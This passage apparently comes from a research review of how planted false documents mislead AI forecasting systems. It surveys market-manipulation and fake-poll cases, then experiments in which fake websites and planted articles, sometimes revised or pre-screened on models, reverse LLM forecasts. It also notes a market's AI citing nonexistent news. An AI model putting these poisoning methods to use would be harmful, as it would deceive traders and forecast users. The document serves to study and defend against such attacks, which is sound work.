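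The size of the price change probably explains part of the disagreement. A 44-point crash with no news behind it offers other traders an obvious bargain. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the effects of their trades lasted because the resulting prices still looked plausible. If so, an attacker who wants a lasting effect is more likely to get it by moving the price only slightly.

But even a brief crash can be worth the money. The October 2004 attack involved about $20,000, and Rhode and Strumpf calculate that the trader would have lost just over a tenth of that by buying back immediately. The attack received wide press coverage, including in the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Commentators suspected an attempt to help John Kerry, Bush's opponent, but nobody proved it. A forecaster that searches the news can also find articles about a price crash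 long after the price has recovered.

During the 2012 presidential election, one trader held a price in place for much longer. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) analysed every trade on the presidential market of the betting exchange Intrade and found one account that had lost almost $7 million backing Mitt Romney. On election day this trader placed huge standing orders to sell Barack Obama contracts at about 70% of their face value and to buy Romney contracts at about 30%. Obama's price on Intrade stayed near 70% of face value for hours, while his price on the rival exchange Betfair moved with the news.

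Other traders who knew Obama's price was too low couldn't push it up. Buying the 15,000 or more Obama contracts on offer at around $7, each of which would pay $10 if he won, would have taken over $100,000, and nobody could transfer new money to Intrade at short notice. The trader spent more than $375,000 holding the price down in the 90 minutes after 7:30 p.m. When the trader withdrew at about 9 p.m., Obama's price quickly rose to match the price on Betfair.

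We can only infer the trader's motive. The trader may simply have expected Romney to win, but Betfair consistently sold the same bet for less, although it was harder for Americans to use. Rothschild and Sethi also considered whether the trader was protecting stock market investments, but found that share prices weren't responding to the candidates' chances in the way this would require. They think it's more likely that someone wanted to keep up donations, morale and turnout. They doubt that it worked, because people could see that Intrade's price differed from the others.

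Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, created such an attacker in the laboratory, with plenty of cash and no interest in trading profits. Their manipulators knew the true answer and earned money only when people watching the market invested in the wrong outcome. They misled the observers who relied on prices, although unaccepted offers still contained useful information. The researchers ran only one session per treatment and deliberately favoured the manipulators, so their result supports the possibility of such an attack but provides little evidence of how often one would succeed.

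### Fake takeover bids

The attackers described so far had to buy or sell something themselves to move a price. An attacker can also move a price by publishing a false document that persuades other people to buy.

On 14 May 2015 a fictitious firm called PTG Capital offered to buy the cosmetics company Avon for $18.75 a share, when the shares cost around $6.50. It announced the bid only through EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) public database of company filings, and didn't issue a press release, as Fortune (2015) reported. Avon's shares rose nearly 15% before the New York Stock Exchange halted trading, and the SEC (2015) put the total rise at 20%.

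The SEC traced the filing to an internet address in Sofia and linked it to a Bulgarian trader. An account he controlled held Avon contracts for difference, which pay out based on changes in a share's price without the holder owning the share. The contracts had been losing value for months. He allegedly sold almost half of them at the inflated price and made about $5,000 more than he otherwise would have.

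The SEC connected the same group to two earlier fake bids. A 2012 filing offered 27% above the market price for Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory, and the chocolate company's shares rose 4.6%. A 2014 press release about Tower Group International sent that company's shares up 32%, according to CFO. The SEC alleged a combined profit of more than $20,000 from the Tower Group scheme.

Traders didn't fully believe these bids. By CFO's figures, the Avon offer was 181% above the market price, so the 20% rise is consistent with traders giving it about an 11% chance of going through (20 ÷ 181). The same calculation gives about 17% for Rocky Mountain. These estimates are rough, because some buyers may have doubted the bid and hoped to resell to people who believed it. But an attacker who announces a very large bid doesn't need to persuade most of the market, since a small average belief was enough to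 raise Avon's price by a fifth.

The evidence of a financial motive is much stronger than in the political cases, because the accounts held losing positions that gained value when the false documents appeared. The SEC's *Bulgarian Defendant in Avon Stock Manipulation Action Arrested in Criminal Case* (2016) describes an alleged plan to sell those positions at inflated prices. The allegations in the SEC's civil case were never tested at trial. The SEC (2020) announced that the two companies that owned the accounts had settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and that the court had entered a default judgment against the trader.

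The companies had to return about $31,270 in profits and interest and pay $1 million in penalties, and the court ordered the trader to pay another $470,000. On those figures, a fraudster who cared only about money would break even if regulators caught roughly one scheme in 50, assuming the fraudster paid the penalties. Someone in a country that protects its residents from foreign courts could accept a much higher risk of being caught.

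The Avon case also weakens the simple defence of having the forecaster trust official websites. A rule that accepted anything on an official site would have accepted the fake bid, which was on EDGAR, the SEC's own filing system. The SEC hadn't checked that a real bidder had written it.

### The Median Strategies polls

In August 2026 an unknown polling firm called Median Strategies published invented polls on three American elections. One gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead over David Crowley in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). Another put Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, about 12 points ahead of her challenger Nithya Raman. The third covered Nevada's race for governor.

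Bass's campaign shared the Los Angeles poll as evidence of momentum, and the California Post reported it as news. On 17 August the firm behind the poll admitted to the Los Angeles Times that its results were fake. It called the project a "short-term social experiment" on how unverified polls spread.

*What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the price of a contract on a Bass victory rose on Kalshi from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes of Median's post. On Polymarket, about 20 accounts traded thousands of contracts in her favour six minutes after the post, in a market where a typical trade that week had been under $10. The Wisconsin and Nevada polls produced no visible market movement.

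The American Prospect followed the Polymarket price for longer. It stood at 61 cents the day before the Los Angeles poll and peaked at 70 cents early on 17 August, before the newspaper exposed the hoax. The poll may have caused some of that rise, but other events in the mayoral campaign could also have moved the price over those days, and there is no market without the fake poll to compare it with. Rasooly and Rozzi avoided this problem by assigning their trades at random.

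Kalshi told NPR, whose article Michigan Public republished, that the small reaction proved that election markets filter out misinformation, because traders lose money when they act on it. Two cents is a small move, but Bass and Hong were each already the favourite, so the fake polls mostly matched what traders already believed. A poll showing Bass far behind would have been a better test of Kalshi's claim.

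Crowley then beat Hong by half a percentage point, after markets had given Hong about a 95% chance of winning, Fortune (2026) reported. The fake poll probably did not cause the markets' error, since prices had not visibly moved in response to it. Genuine polls had also shown Crowley well behind. Eddie Vale, a strategist who worked for Crowley, complained to NPR that the markets only react late to polls and news. If he is right, an AI forecaster that reads both a poll and the market price may count the same evidence twice.

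The evidence so far suggests that the polls were not the betting scheme many people assumed. Their author, a 21-year-old recent graduate, says he placed no bets on the races. He has a Kalshi account, and two people with knowledge of his trades told NPR that the company had found no bets on those races in it. A Polymarket employee said he didn't appear to have an account there, though Polymarket's overseas site lets people trade anonymously. The American Prospect found no clear pattern of someone buying heavily and then selling after the price rose. The people who bought Bass contracts within minutes may simply have believed the poll.

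The major poll databases run by the New York Times, FiftyPlusOne and RealClearPolitics didn't include Median's polls. The Times and FiftyPlusOne noticed that Median hadn't explained who ran it, asked for more information and excluded the polls when they got no answer. Mary Radcliffe, head of research at FiftyPlusOne, admitted that plausible answers might have led the site to include the polls. An established relationship with a client doesn't guarantee that a firm's polls are real, either. In 2010 the political blog Daily Kos said that the firm Research 2000 had supplied it with fraudulent polls.

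Fake polls are an extreme case of the wider problem of misleading polls. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (2026) reports that misleading polls influenced donors and news coverage throughout the 2026 primaries. A forecasting system that learned to reject only fake polls would still read many other misleading ones.

### From human readers to AI forecasters

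The known victims in all of these cases were people: traders, journalists, campaign staff and, in Deck and colleagues' laboratory, paid observers. None of the accounts identifies an AI forecaster as the target or measures whether one read the false material. The cases show that people will publish false documents for money or attention, and that doing so can be cheap. Median needed only a website and social media posts, and the Avon bid needed one filing. Experiments are needed to measure how often an AI forecaster would find such a document and treat it as true.

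The human defences that worked may not protect forecasting systems. The poll databases wrote to Median and waited for an answer, whereas the forecasting systems described earlier search for and read documents without contacting the publisher. A system could still notice that a poll lacks a named director or a description of its sample, but an attacker can invent those details too, and would not have to keep up a conversation with someone like Radcliffe.

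Repetition could make a forecasting system overconfident. Before 17 August, a search for news on the Los Angeles race could have returned Median's own post, the Bass campaign's endorsement of it and the California Post's article. These look like three sources, and the campaign and the newspaper are independent of Median, but all three rely on the same invented numbers. The attacker wrote only Median's post, and the campaign and the newspaper spread its numbers for free.

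The speed of exposure also matters. The New York Stock Exchange quickly halted trading in Avon and reporters soon published warnings, so a system asked about Avon the next day could have found both the fake bid and the warnings. No one exposed the Los Angeles poll for several days. A system that made a forecast during that time would have found no correction, and if it didn't update its forecasts, it would have kept the error even after the poll was exposed.

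The known cases are also a biased sample. Median confessed, and the SEC caught the Bulgarian trader partly by comparing trades across several similar schemes. Someone who planted one small, believable report and made one small trade would be much harder to notice, so we can't tell from published cases how common such attacks are.

False reports connected to a market can also appear without an attack. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) found references to nonexistent news stories in timelines written by Polymarket's AI. An operator who finds a false claim in a forecaster's sources therefore still has to work out whether someone planted it.

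## Experiments that place a false article in front of the forecaster

*FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is mainly a benchmark of questions about upcoming events, but it also describes five cases in which the researchers built a fake website to support an unlikely answer. In July 2025, they gave these sites to four commercial research agents, which search the web at length before they answer. One site supported the answer that Jim Walden, who had the lowest betting odds, would finish second in New York's mayoral election. The answers the researchers tried to get for the next NBA champion included the Shanghai Sharks, who don't play in the NBA.

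Search engines were unlikely to find such new sites, so the researchers put the site's address in the question, described it as breaking news and asked the agent to look for more sources. If that didn't mislead the agent, they used a language model to revise the site and tried again. The fake sites eventually misled the agents from OpenAI, Doubao and Qwen in all five cases, although these agents had read other pages too. They never misled Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which refused to cite them. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Google's search data may help its agent recognise new or low-quality websites.

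Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, and repeated attempts make success more likely. These attackers could also see the agent's answers, which an attacker who can only publish articles can't. Gemini's resistance is encouraging, but if it came from distrust of an unknown website, it is weak evidence of how Gemini would treat a false report from a familiar one.

### 491 questions with controls

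Zhang and Stadie ran a much larger forced-context test. They gave a model five passages to read before forecasting, with one planted article at the top and four genuine passages below it. They then compared the forecast with the same system's clean forecast, made with no planted article.

Of their 491 questions, 183 are about what a stock will return over one or five days, how it will respond to an economic event, or how two stocks will compare. The other 308 come from ForecastBench, Polymarket and Kalshi and cover sports, politics and economic releases. All of them date from February to August 2026. The researchers chose the direction of each attack before running it. On the market questions, they almost always argued for the outcome that traders considered less likely.

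The researchers tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash in every experiment, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20 in only some. They built eight forecasting systems around these five models. Five of these systems search once and forecast once, and differ only in how they search. A sixth repeats the whole process eight times and takes the median. The last two are the rebuilt AIA Forecaster and Grok system. In the forced-context test, the first six systems start from the same five passages, so a better search method can't help any of them.

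Language models that were not being tested wrote the planted articles. The stock articles reported an invented event but contained no price or forecast, so the forecaster had to work out the consequences. The market articles could include figures and quotations from invented sources, but not the answer to the question. The researchers compared the articles' writing style with that of genuine news, searched the web for real reports of the same events, and read every article before using it.

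The researchers also tested each stock article on a separate model and used it only if that model moved its forecast in the intended direction after reading it. This screening probably makes the stock results higher than they would be for untested articles, but it is fair because a real attacker could run the same test on any available model. For the market questions, the researchers recorded the test result but didn't reject articles that failed.

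Forecasts can also change for reasons unrelated to the attack, so the experiment needed controls. The researchers ran the clean system twice to see how often its forecast changed direction by chance. On 57 stock questions and 90 market questions, they put a fresh genuine article in the planted article's position to see how much any new document would change the forecast. They also asked each model about recent events without letting it search, and the models knew almost none of them. Grok 4.20 named one correct outcome, but leaving out that question and four with faulty planted articles didn't change the overall market result.

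### How often one article reversed the forecast

The planted article reversed 82% of the stock forecasts and 74% of the market forecasts that had opposed it. When the forecast made without the article already agreed with it, the forecast stayed on that side 90% of the time for stocks and 95% for markets. Between two runs without the article, 17% of the stock forecasts that had opposed it also reversed. The baseline reversal rate for market questions was 5%, measured on runs in which the system did its own search and didn't find the planted article.

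The table shows reversal rates by question type when the researchers forced the article into each system's context. The stock column covers the 100 questions that all three systems answered, so its first figure is 80%, not 82%.

| System | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 80% | 51% | 88% | 83% |
| AIA Forecaster | 54% | 31% | 63% | 62% |
| Grok system | 93% | 33% | 77% | 69% |

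Sports forecasts were the hardest to reverse in every system, possibly because they rest on a long public record of results. A single report about one player or training session carries little weight against that record. But a political question can depend on one person's decision, which an attacker can make up in a planted article.

A stock forecast is often close to zero, so a small change can turn a predicted rise into a predicted fall. The 82% would be less worrying if most of the reversals were of this kind, but one planted article also reversed 76% of forecasts on 83 questions where the clean forecast opposed the article and was large enough to act on.

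Grok 4.20 followed the false article most often on stocks, reversing 97% of the forecasts that had opposed it. GLM-5.3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 75%. On market questions, all four models tested fell between 73% and 77%, so the stock results don't reliably rank the models by how easy they are to fool.

The direction of the article mattered much more than its presence. Zhang and Stadie counted how often a decision changed, which for stocks means a switch between up, down and no call, and for markets a move across 0.5:

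| Article in the first position | Stock decisions changed | Market decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 64% | 52% |
| Genuine | 22% | 17% |

On stocks the planted article also moved the typical forecast by 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.2 points for the genuine one.

This comparison rules out that any new document would have had the same effect, but it doesn't show that false reports are more persuasive than true ones. The genuine articles weren't chosen for their importance or for their disagreement with the forecast, so a genuine report of an equally dramatic event might have moved the forecast just as far.

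Forecasters should change their minds when something important happens. Suppose a system gives a bill a 30% chance of passing and then reads that the bill's main opponent has switched sides, which would raise the chance to 90% if it were true. If the system thinks the report is genuine with probability *r*, its forecast should be 0.9*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*), which passes 50% once *r* is more than one third. A reversal therefore requires only partial trust in the article, though more than human traders seem to have placed in the fake Avon bid. At the 11% suggested by Avon's share price, the forecast for the bill would rise only to about 37%.

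Nearly every news report in an ordinary archive is genuine, so a high value of *r* is a sensible starting point, and the attacker exploits this. The value should be lower for the few questions that someone has a reason to attack, but the forecasting system has no way to identify those questions.

Planted articles had less effect on longer-range forecasts. On a separate set of ForecastBench questions about 37 stocks, a planted article reversed 72% of opposed forecasts for the next 7 days and 54% of those for the next 30. The AIA Forecaster's rate fell from 53% to 38%, and the Grok system's from 95% to 39%. This decline would make it harder for an attacker to influence a long-term plan, but it doesn't hinder one who wants to profit from a trade this week.

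### Why the larger systems resisted more, and when they didn't

When one false article opposed a stock forecast, the AIA Forecaster, which uses ten agents, reversed the forecast 54% of the time, compared with 80% for a single search. These figures cover the three models that ran every experiment.

Most of that protection came from extra reading. Each agent reads about 22 passages, so the planted article makes up a much smaller share of its evidence than it does for a system that reads five. The article changed the decision in 60% of single-search forecasts, 39% of forecasts by individual AIA agents, and 34% of the system's final forecasts, which average ten agents. Averaging therefore lowered the rate by only five percentage points. It works well when forecasters make different mistakes, but the researchers had put the same false article in the first search result of all ten agents.

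The protection almost disappeared when the researchers ran the same system on Grok 4.20, which reversed 96% of opposed stock forecasts. The rebuilt Grok system showed a similar pattern, reversing 60% with the other three models and 93% with Grok 4.20. So an operator who replaces only the model inside a forecasting system can make it much easier to manipulate, even if the new model forecasts better on genuine news.

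### What forcing the article leaves out

A forced-context test can't measure how often a system would find the article on its own. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments, that rate ranged from a few percent of runs to about 90%. Forcing also gives the article the best position. When Lu and Zhang left the ranking to an ordinary search, lower-ranked articles had less effect. The forced results are therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what an attacker would achieve.

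The experiments also leave out any response to the false report. The archives contain only genuine news from the two weeks before each question, so they can't include a denial from the company or a journalist's warning. In the Avon case, such warnings appeared quickly. The experiments are therefore most relevant to the first hours after publication, before anyone has noticed the article, which is also when an attacker would want to trade.

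Nobody gave the same articles to human forecasters. People who read five short passages, one of them an invented report from an unfamiliar news wire, might reverse their forecasts nearly as often. So although the models were easy to mislead under these conditions, the results don't show whether they are easier to mislead than people.

### Can the models recognise a planted article?

Zhang and Stadie tested whether the models are misled by planted articles because they can't recognise them. They showed four models the passages from 195 of the forced contexts, one passage at a time, along with the forecast date, and asked whether each was fabricated.

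The models flagged 98% of the planted articles. But they also flagged 46% of the genuine passages, and the rate varied widely:

| Model | Planted articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |

These models are trained on data that ends at a certain date. Neither a real merger announced last week nor an invented one appears in that data, so many of the models treat both as doubtful.

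A flag is therefore weak evidence that a passage was planted. In a context with one planted and four genuine passages, the average model flags 0.98 planted passages and 4 × 0.46 = 1.84 genuine ones, so only about 35% of its flags are correct. Planted articles are surely much rarer in ordinary news. If one passage in 1,000 were planted, only about one flag in 470 would be correct. An operator who discarded every flagged passage would lose a large part of the genuine news.

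However, when the researchers told the models that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models identified it in 94% of contexts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The models can evidently rank a planted article as more suspicious than the genuine passages beside it, but they lack a threshold for when a passage is suspicious enough to reject.

Zhang and Stadie conclude that the model can't verify the article. They're right that it has no independent way to check whether the event happened, but the 94% result shows that it has useful information that it doesn't apply when it forecasts. Using that information is difficult because in real use nobody can tell the model that one of its sources is false, and usually none of them is. It's also unclear how much of the signal comes from the invented event and how much from the way language models write. If it's mostly the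 writing, a more careful attacker could remove the signal.

### What the models wrote about their reasons

The instructions for each forecast warned the model that the evidence might be unreliable and told it to weigh it critically. To find out whether the models did so, Zhang and Stadie had another model read the written reasons for every attacked forecast and judge whether the forecast relied on the invented event and whether the reasons expressed any doubt that the event was real. They checked a sample of these judgements themselves.

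In the single-search systems, 95% of the forecasts relied on the invented event and only 6% of the written reasons questioned it, even counting words such as "reportedly" and "unconfirmed" as doubt. The rates for individual AIA agents were 77% and 4%. A general warning in the instructions evidently wasn't enough to make the models check what they read.

A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why it gave a particular forecast. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing genuine articles, one at a time, from the evidence given to a small model trained for forecasting. In 460 cases the removal changed the model's stated probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of those cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between ordinary runs, so it did not show that the model had relied on the removed article.

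They then did the reverse and inserted one misleading article, written by an older Claude model, into each of 489 questions. The forecaster cited the article and followed it on 81% of the questions, mentioned it but did not follow it on 15%, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with reversal, because a forecast can follow an article without changing sides. But they suggest that models usually cite a planted article when they use it, which makes the high rates in Zhang and Stadie's audit more believable.

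Lu and Zhang describe both this experiment and the *FutureX* cases as qualitative. That seems fair for the *FutureX* cases, which involved five fake websites, but less so for Sarfati and colleagues' test on 489 questions, although they didn't measure how much the false articles reduced accuracy.

When a forecaster openly cites a false article, the citation helps only those who read the reasons and know the event is invented. Other readers may think the forecaster has found important news. Sarfati and colleagues also built a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the model's answer is correct. When they added or removed an article, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of cases. A tool like this could show an operator that an article had influenced the forecast even when the written reasons didn't mention it, but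 not whether the article was true.

Asking for longer reasoning may not help much. In a larger version of the same forecaster, the answer given immediately, without reasoning, matched the usual answer on 67% of the test questions. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Sarfati and colleagues didn't repeat this test with false articles, so reasoning could be more useful in that case.

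### A supervisor that notices the problem

The AIA Forecaster's supervisor was the only component that regularly checked where a claim came from. In 29% of attacked runs, it flagged that the event rested on a single wire report or was missing from other coverage.

The supervisor rarely made a difference, because it was confident enough to override the agents in only 10 of the 300 runs with a forced article. If a report seems suspect but the supervisor can't disprove it, the supervisor will probably not be highly confident. The system then falls back on the average of ten agents that have all read the article. Relying on that average makes sense when the agents' errors are independent, but not when the agents share a false source.

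Overriding the agents more often might not have improved the forecasts. In another test, where the system ran its own searches, the supervisor replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast towards the planted article. In all 11, the supervisor's own searches had returned the article. It had apparently searched for evidence to settle the agents' disagreement and found the same false report that had caused it.

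### Two planted articles that disagree

Zhang and Stadie tested their pair of contradictory articles, which is meant to produce a no call, on 41 stock questions with the single-search systems. They counted a five-day stock forecast of less than 1.5 percentage points in either direction as a no call.

Far fewer forecasts were too small to act on when the model saw planted articles, even when two articles opposed each other. The share was 68% without planted articles, 30% with one, and 31% with two opposing articles. The typical forecast with both articles present was nearly twice as large as the one without any. A fund that would have stayed out of the market on most of these questions would instead have traded on most of them, in a direction that depended on which invented event the model gave more weight to.

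When the researchers planted one article, 86% of forecasts took the direction it argued for. This share fell to 44% when they added an opposing article after it, and to 35% when they put the opposing article first. Being placed first therefore added about 9 percentage points on average, and the content of the articles mattered more. When the second article was a genuine one instead, the share was 87%.

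The order of the articles affected a five-day forecast of Texas Instruments' share price far more than it affected most forecasts. With only genuine news, the model forecast a rise of 0.6%, which counts as no call. The researchers then added two planted articles, one about a large supply contract with Apple and one about a government lawsuit for price fixing. With the contract first, the model forecast a rise of 4.0% and gave the lawsuit little weight because it was small compared with the size of the company. With the lawsuit first, it forecast a fall of 6.5% and gave the lawsuit the most weight. The two forecasts average to a fall of 1.25%, which would also have been no call. An operator could catch cases like this by running the same passages in several orders.

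The models usually noticed the contradiction, mentioning it in their written reasons for 83% of the forecasts made with both articles, but none of the 614 written reasons hedged on the direction. The test format may partly explain this. It required a single number and did not allow the model to refuse, so the model could express doubt in the forecast itself only by choosing a smaller number or calling the direction flat. A system that asked for a range of possible returns might have revealed more uncertainty. But opposite effects should partly cancel even in a single number, and in the single-search systems they rarely did.

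The opposing articles cancelled each other out more in the AIA Forecaster, because some agents followed one and some followed the other. When the opposing article was present, the share of forecasts that followed the attacker's first article fell from 79% to 53%, and the share of "no" calls rose from 54% to 61%. That was still below the 76% the system gave when it had read only genuine news.

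## Experiments that leave the false article for the forecaster to find

A planted article can't change a forecast if the system never reads it. In an own-retrieval test, researchers add the article to the archive and let the system search as usual. They record the article's exposure, which is the share of runs in which it enters the text the model forecasts from. They also count how many opposed forecasts reverse, including those for which the system didn't find the article.

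Lu and Zhang ran tests of this kind, as did Zhang and Stadie, and their results seem to conflict. In Lu and Zhang's archive, an ordinary search found planted articles 84% of the time, and each extra article strengthened the attack. In Zhang and Stadie's archive, most simple search methods found the planted article in fewer than 5% of runs, and extra copies barely helped. Most of the conflict probably arises because the two studies asked different kinds of questions and wrote their articles differently.

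### 500 questions and 17.4 million articles

Lu and Zhang took 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench. Two thirds came from Polymarket, and only 15% of the 500 resolved yes. For each question, the forecaster writes five search queries, then searches the previous 60 days of news with those queries and the question itself. At the archive's average rate, 60 days of news contains about two million articles.

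The search compares embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and returns the 20 closest articles. As in Halawi and colleagues' pipeline, a model then rates the articles' relevance, here from 1 to 6, and summarises the ones it keeps. The system reports the median of five forecasts.

The experiment covers three forecasters, all built on small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model):

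- The basic Qwen forecaster uses Qwen2.5-7B and keeps up to ten articles with a rating of at least 4.
- The cautious Qwen forecaster uses the same model but keeps at most five articles, with a rating of at least 5. Its instructions tell it to rely heavily on base rates and to distrust speculative reports.
- The Hermes forecaster uses a model built on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same settings as the basic Qwen forecaster.

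Qwen2.5-7B also wrote the planted articles, each from one of eight editorial angles, such as a breaking report, an analysis or a regional reaction.

The researchers added two controls. First, they ran each forecaster twice without an attack, and 12% of the basic Qwen forecaster's forecasts switched between "yes" and "no" by chance. Second, they planted five neutral articles per question, which covered the topic without favouring either answer. They needed this control because these small models raise their forecasts after reading almost any article. The models' average forecast was 0.20 when the search returned no articles and 0.46 when it returned three to five. The neutral articles alone moved 30% of the basic forecaster's "no" forecasts above 0.5.

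### From one article to ten

One planted article arguing for yes reversed 56% of the forecasts in which the basic Qwen forecaster had favored no. Three articles reversed 70%, five reversed 74% and ten reversed 89%. The average forecast rose by 0.13 with one article and by 0.27 with ten, so the nine additional articles together added about as much as the first.

Subtracting the placebo's 30% from the 74% for five articles leaves 44 percentage points. This correction is probably too strict, because the neutral articles were also invented, and one was not neutral on its question. It reported subpoenas and a reserve shortfall at the cryptocurrency company Tether, when the question was whether Tether would become insolvent. The 56% for a single article is harder to correct, because the placebo always used five.

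The attack also worked when the articles argued for no. Five such articles lowered the average forecast by 0.097, while five neutral articles raised it by 0.036, a difference of 0.133. For articles arguing for yes, the difference was 0.179. The attacker didn't need to know which model the forecaster used, since articles written by Qwen reversed 76% of the Hermes forecaster's forecasts that had opposed the articles' position.

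Metaculus questions were harder to attack. Five articles reversed 58% of the opposed forecasts on them, compared with 74% on Polymarket questions. Lu and Zhang note that Metaculus questions look further ahead and have more detailed resolution rules. The Metaculus sample has only 57 questions, but the result fits the weaker effect that Zhang and Stadie found on 30-day stock forecasts.

Some of these articles were blunt. When asked whether Tether would become insolvent in 2025, the basic forecaster gave a 15% chance before the attack and 95% after it. One of the five articles reported that Tether had filed for bankruptcy, which would practically settle the question if true. The same article quoted an analyst with placeholder names for both her and her employer, Jane Doe at "XYZ Investment Bank".

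A larger model might have noticed those placeholder names, but a more capable author would not have written them. Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models may be more sceptical. Zhang and Stadie didn't let their articles state the answer, but a single article still reversed about three quarters of opposed forecasts on market questions when they forced it into the context.

### Search rank and the stricter filter

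The higher a planted article ranked in the search results, the more the forecast moved. In the runs with five planted articles, the average forecast rose by 0.26 when one of them ranked first and by 0.08 when the highest-ranked one was between 7th and 20th. The average hardly changed when the search found none of them. When planted articles made up at least three quarters of what the forecaster kept, the average rise was 0.39.

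These figures compare different questions, so they don't isolate the effect of rank. If few genuine articles cover a question, a planted article will rank higher, and the model will also have less evidence against it. When Zhang and Stadie swapped the order of two opposing articles on the same questions, putting an article first made a difference of only about 9 percentage points.

The cautious Qwen forecaster was the most accurate of the three news-reading forecasters before the attack, but it was easier to manipulate than the basic version. Five planted articles raised its average forecast by 0.22 more than neutral ones did, compared with 0.18 for the basic version. Reversal rates were similar, at 77% for the cautious version and 74% for the basic one.

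Lu and Zhang blame the stricter relevance filter. Planted articles received an average rating of 5.8 and genuine ones 3.4, so raising the minimum from 4 to 5 removed mostly genuine news. On average, planted articles took 3.7 of the five places in the cautious forecaster's context and 4.1 of the ten in the basic forecaster's.

Those figures probably exaggerate the difference, because ten articles is a maximum. Another test in the same paper makes one forecast for each article kept and one without articles. It made about seven forecasts per question on average, which suggests that the basic forecaster usually kept about six articles. If so, the planted share rose from about two thirds to three quarters. The two versions also had different instructions, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra vulnerability came from the filter.

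The cautious instructions may even have helped the attacker. They told the model to distrust reports from a single source and to move its forecast far from the base rate only for concrete, confirmed developments, and five articles about the same invented development can look like confirmation.

### The publisher's name

Lu and Zhang labelled the same articles as coming from different publishers. The average forecast rose by 0.215 when the label was a major wire service, 0.212 when it was an obscure website and 0.214 when it was one of the outlets that appeared most often in the archive. They conclude that an article's publisher doesn't affect the forecast, so the attacker doesn't need to imitate a respected newspaper.

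But the forecasting model may never have seen the publisher's name. It read summaries, and the instructions for writing them called for facts useful to a forecaster but didn't require naming who had reported them. The experiment shows that this pipeline doesn't take publishers into account, but the model itself might if the summaries named them.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that models do respond to source labels when two sources contradict each other. They gave 13 open models, including Qwen2.5-7B, two tables with conflicting facts about a fictional person, building or company. Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

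Repetition overrode this preference. All 13 models favoured a social media user's table over the government's when the user's table appeared twice. They still favoured the government's table when two users' names appeared above a single copy of the other one. Repeating the text therefore influenced the models much more than increasing the number of users named as its source. The task was far simpler than forecasting, with a forced choice and no written reasoning, but the result suggests that a respected name offers little protection against a story that appears several times.

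Other reports may also never contradict a false story, because genuine outlets don't deny events they have never heard of. A model that gives more weight to reliable publishers may therefore find nothing from them to weigh against the planted article.

### Why one search misses the article and another finds it

Zhang and Stadie measured exposure on their stock questions with one planted article in the archive. The first five systems in the table search to make a single forecast and normally give the model five passages to read.

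| System | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Embedding search | 2% |
| Three queries written by the model | 4% |
| Alternating search and reasoning | 3% |
| Embedding search, after which the model drops poor results | 3% |
| Hybrid search | 15% |
| Rebuilt AIA Forecaster | 88% |
| Rebuilt Grok system | 90% |

The first five figures come from 183 questions and the last two from a subset of 60. On that subset, the hybrid search found the article 17% of the time. The choice of model did not measurably affect exposure in the single-search systems.

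A hybrid search combines embeddings with keyword matching, then uses another model to read the query alongside each of the best 20 passages and choose five. This favours an article about exactly the right company and event, which an embedding search treats as one of many passages about that company. Exposure also depends on the competing news. With the hybrid search, it ranged from 7% to 29% across the four two-week archives of stock news.

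The effect of competition from genuine articles is clearest on questions about whether a price would pass a certain level. When the researchers forced the planted article into the context, it reversed 88% of opposed forecasts on these questions, but the hybrid search found it only 5% of the time. The archive already held many genuine price reports, which ranked above the planted article.

This probably explains why Lu and Zhang's search found planted articles so often, even though it used embeddings alone and covered an archive thousands of times larger. One of their questions asked whether Igor Kurganov would win a poker championship, a subject that few genuine articles cover. A planted article about a large company's share price would compete with everything the press published about the company that fortnight. Their search also returned 20 articles per question, not five, and their author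 model wrote each planted article to support a particular answer to the question. An archive's total size therefore seems to matter less than how much genuine news it holds on the same subject.

Another possible explanation is that search tools prefer machine-written text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 search models on 14 collections of human passages and machine-written versions with the same meaning. Models trained mainly on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages nearly always favoured the machine-written versions.

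General-purpose search models had mixed preferences, including one from the BGE family, which Lu and Zhang used, as did Zhang and Stadie. But that model's preference for machine-written text was strongest on a set of financial questions. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) looked at the next step in such a pipeline and found that a language model didn't rate documents as more relevant after another model had rewritten them. So the planted articles' high relevance ratings probably come more from their subject than from their style.

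### Ten agents and many searches

The rebuilt AIA Forecaster and Grok system also use the hybrid search, but they search many times. Each of the AIA Forecaster's ten agents can search up to six times, as can each of the Grok system's eight runs.

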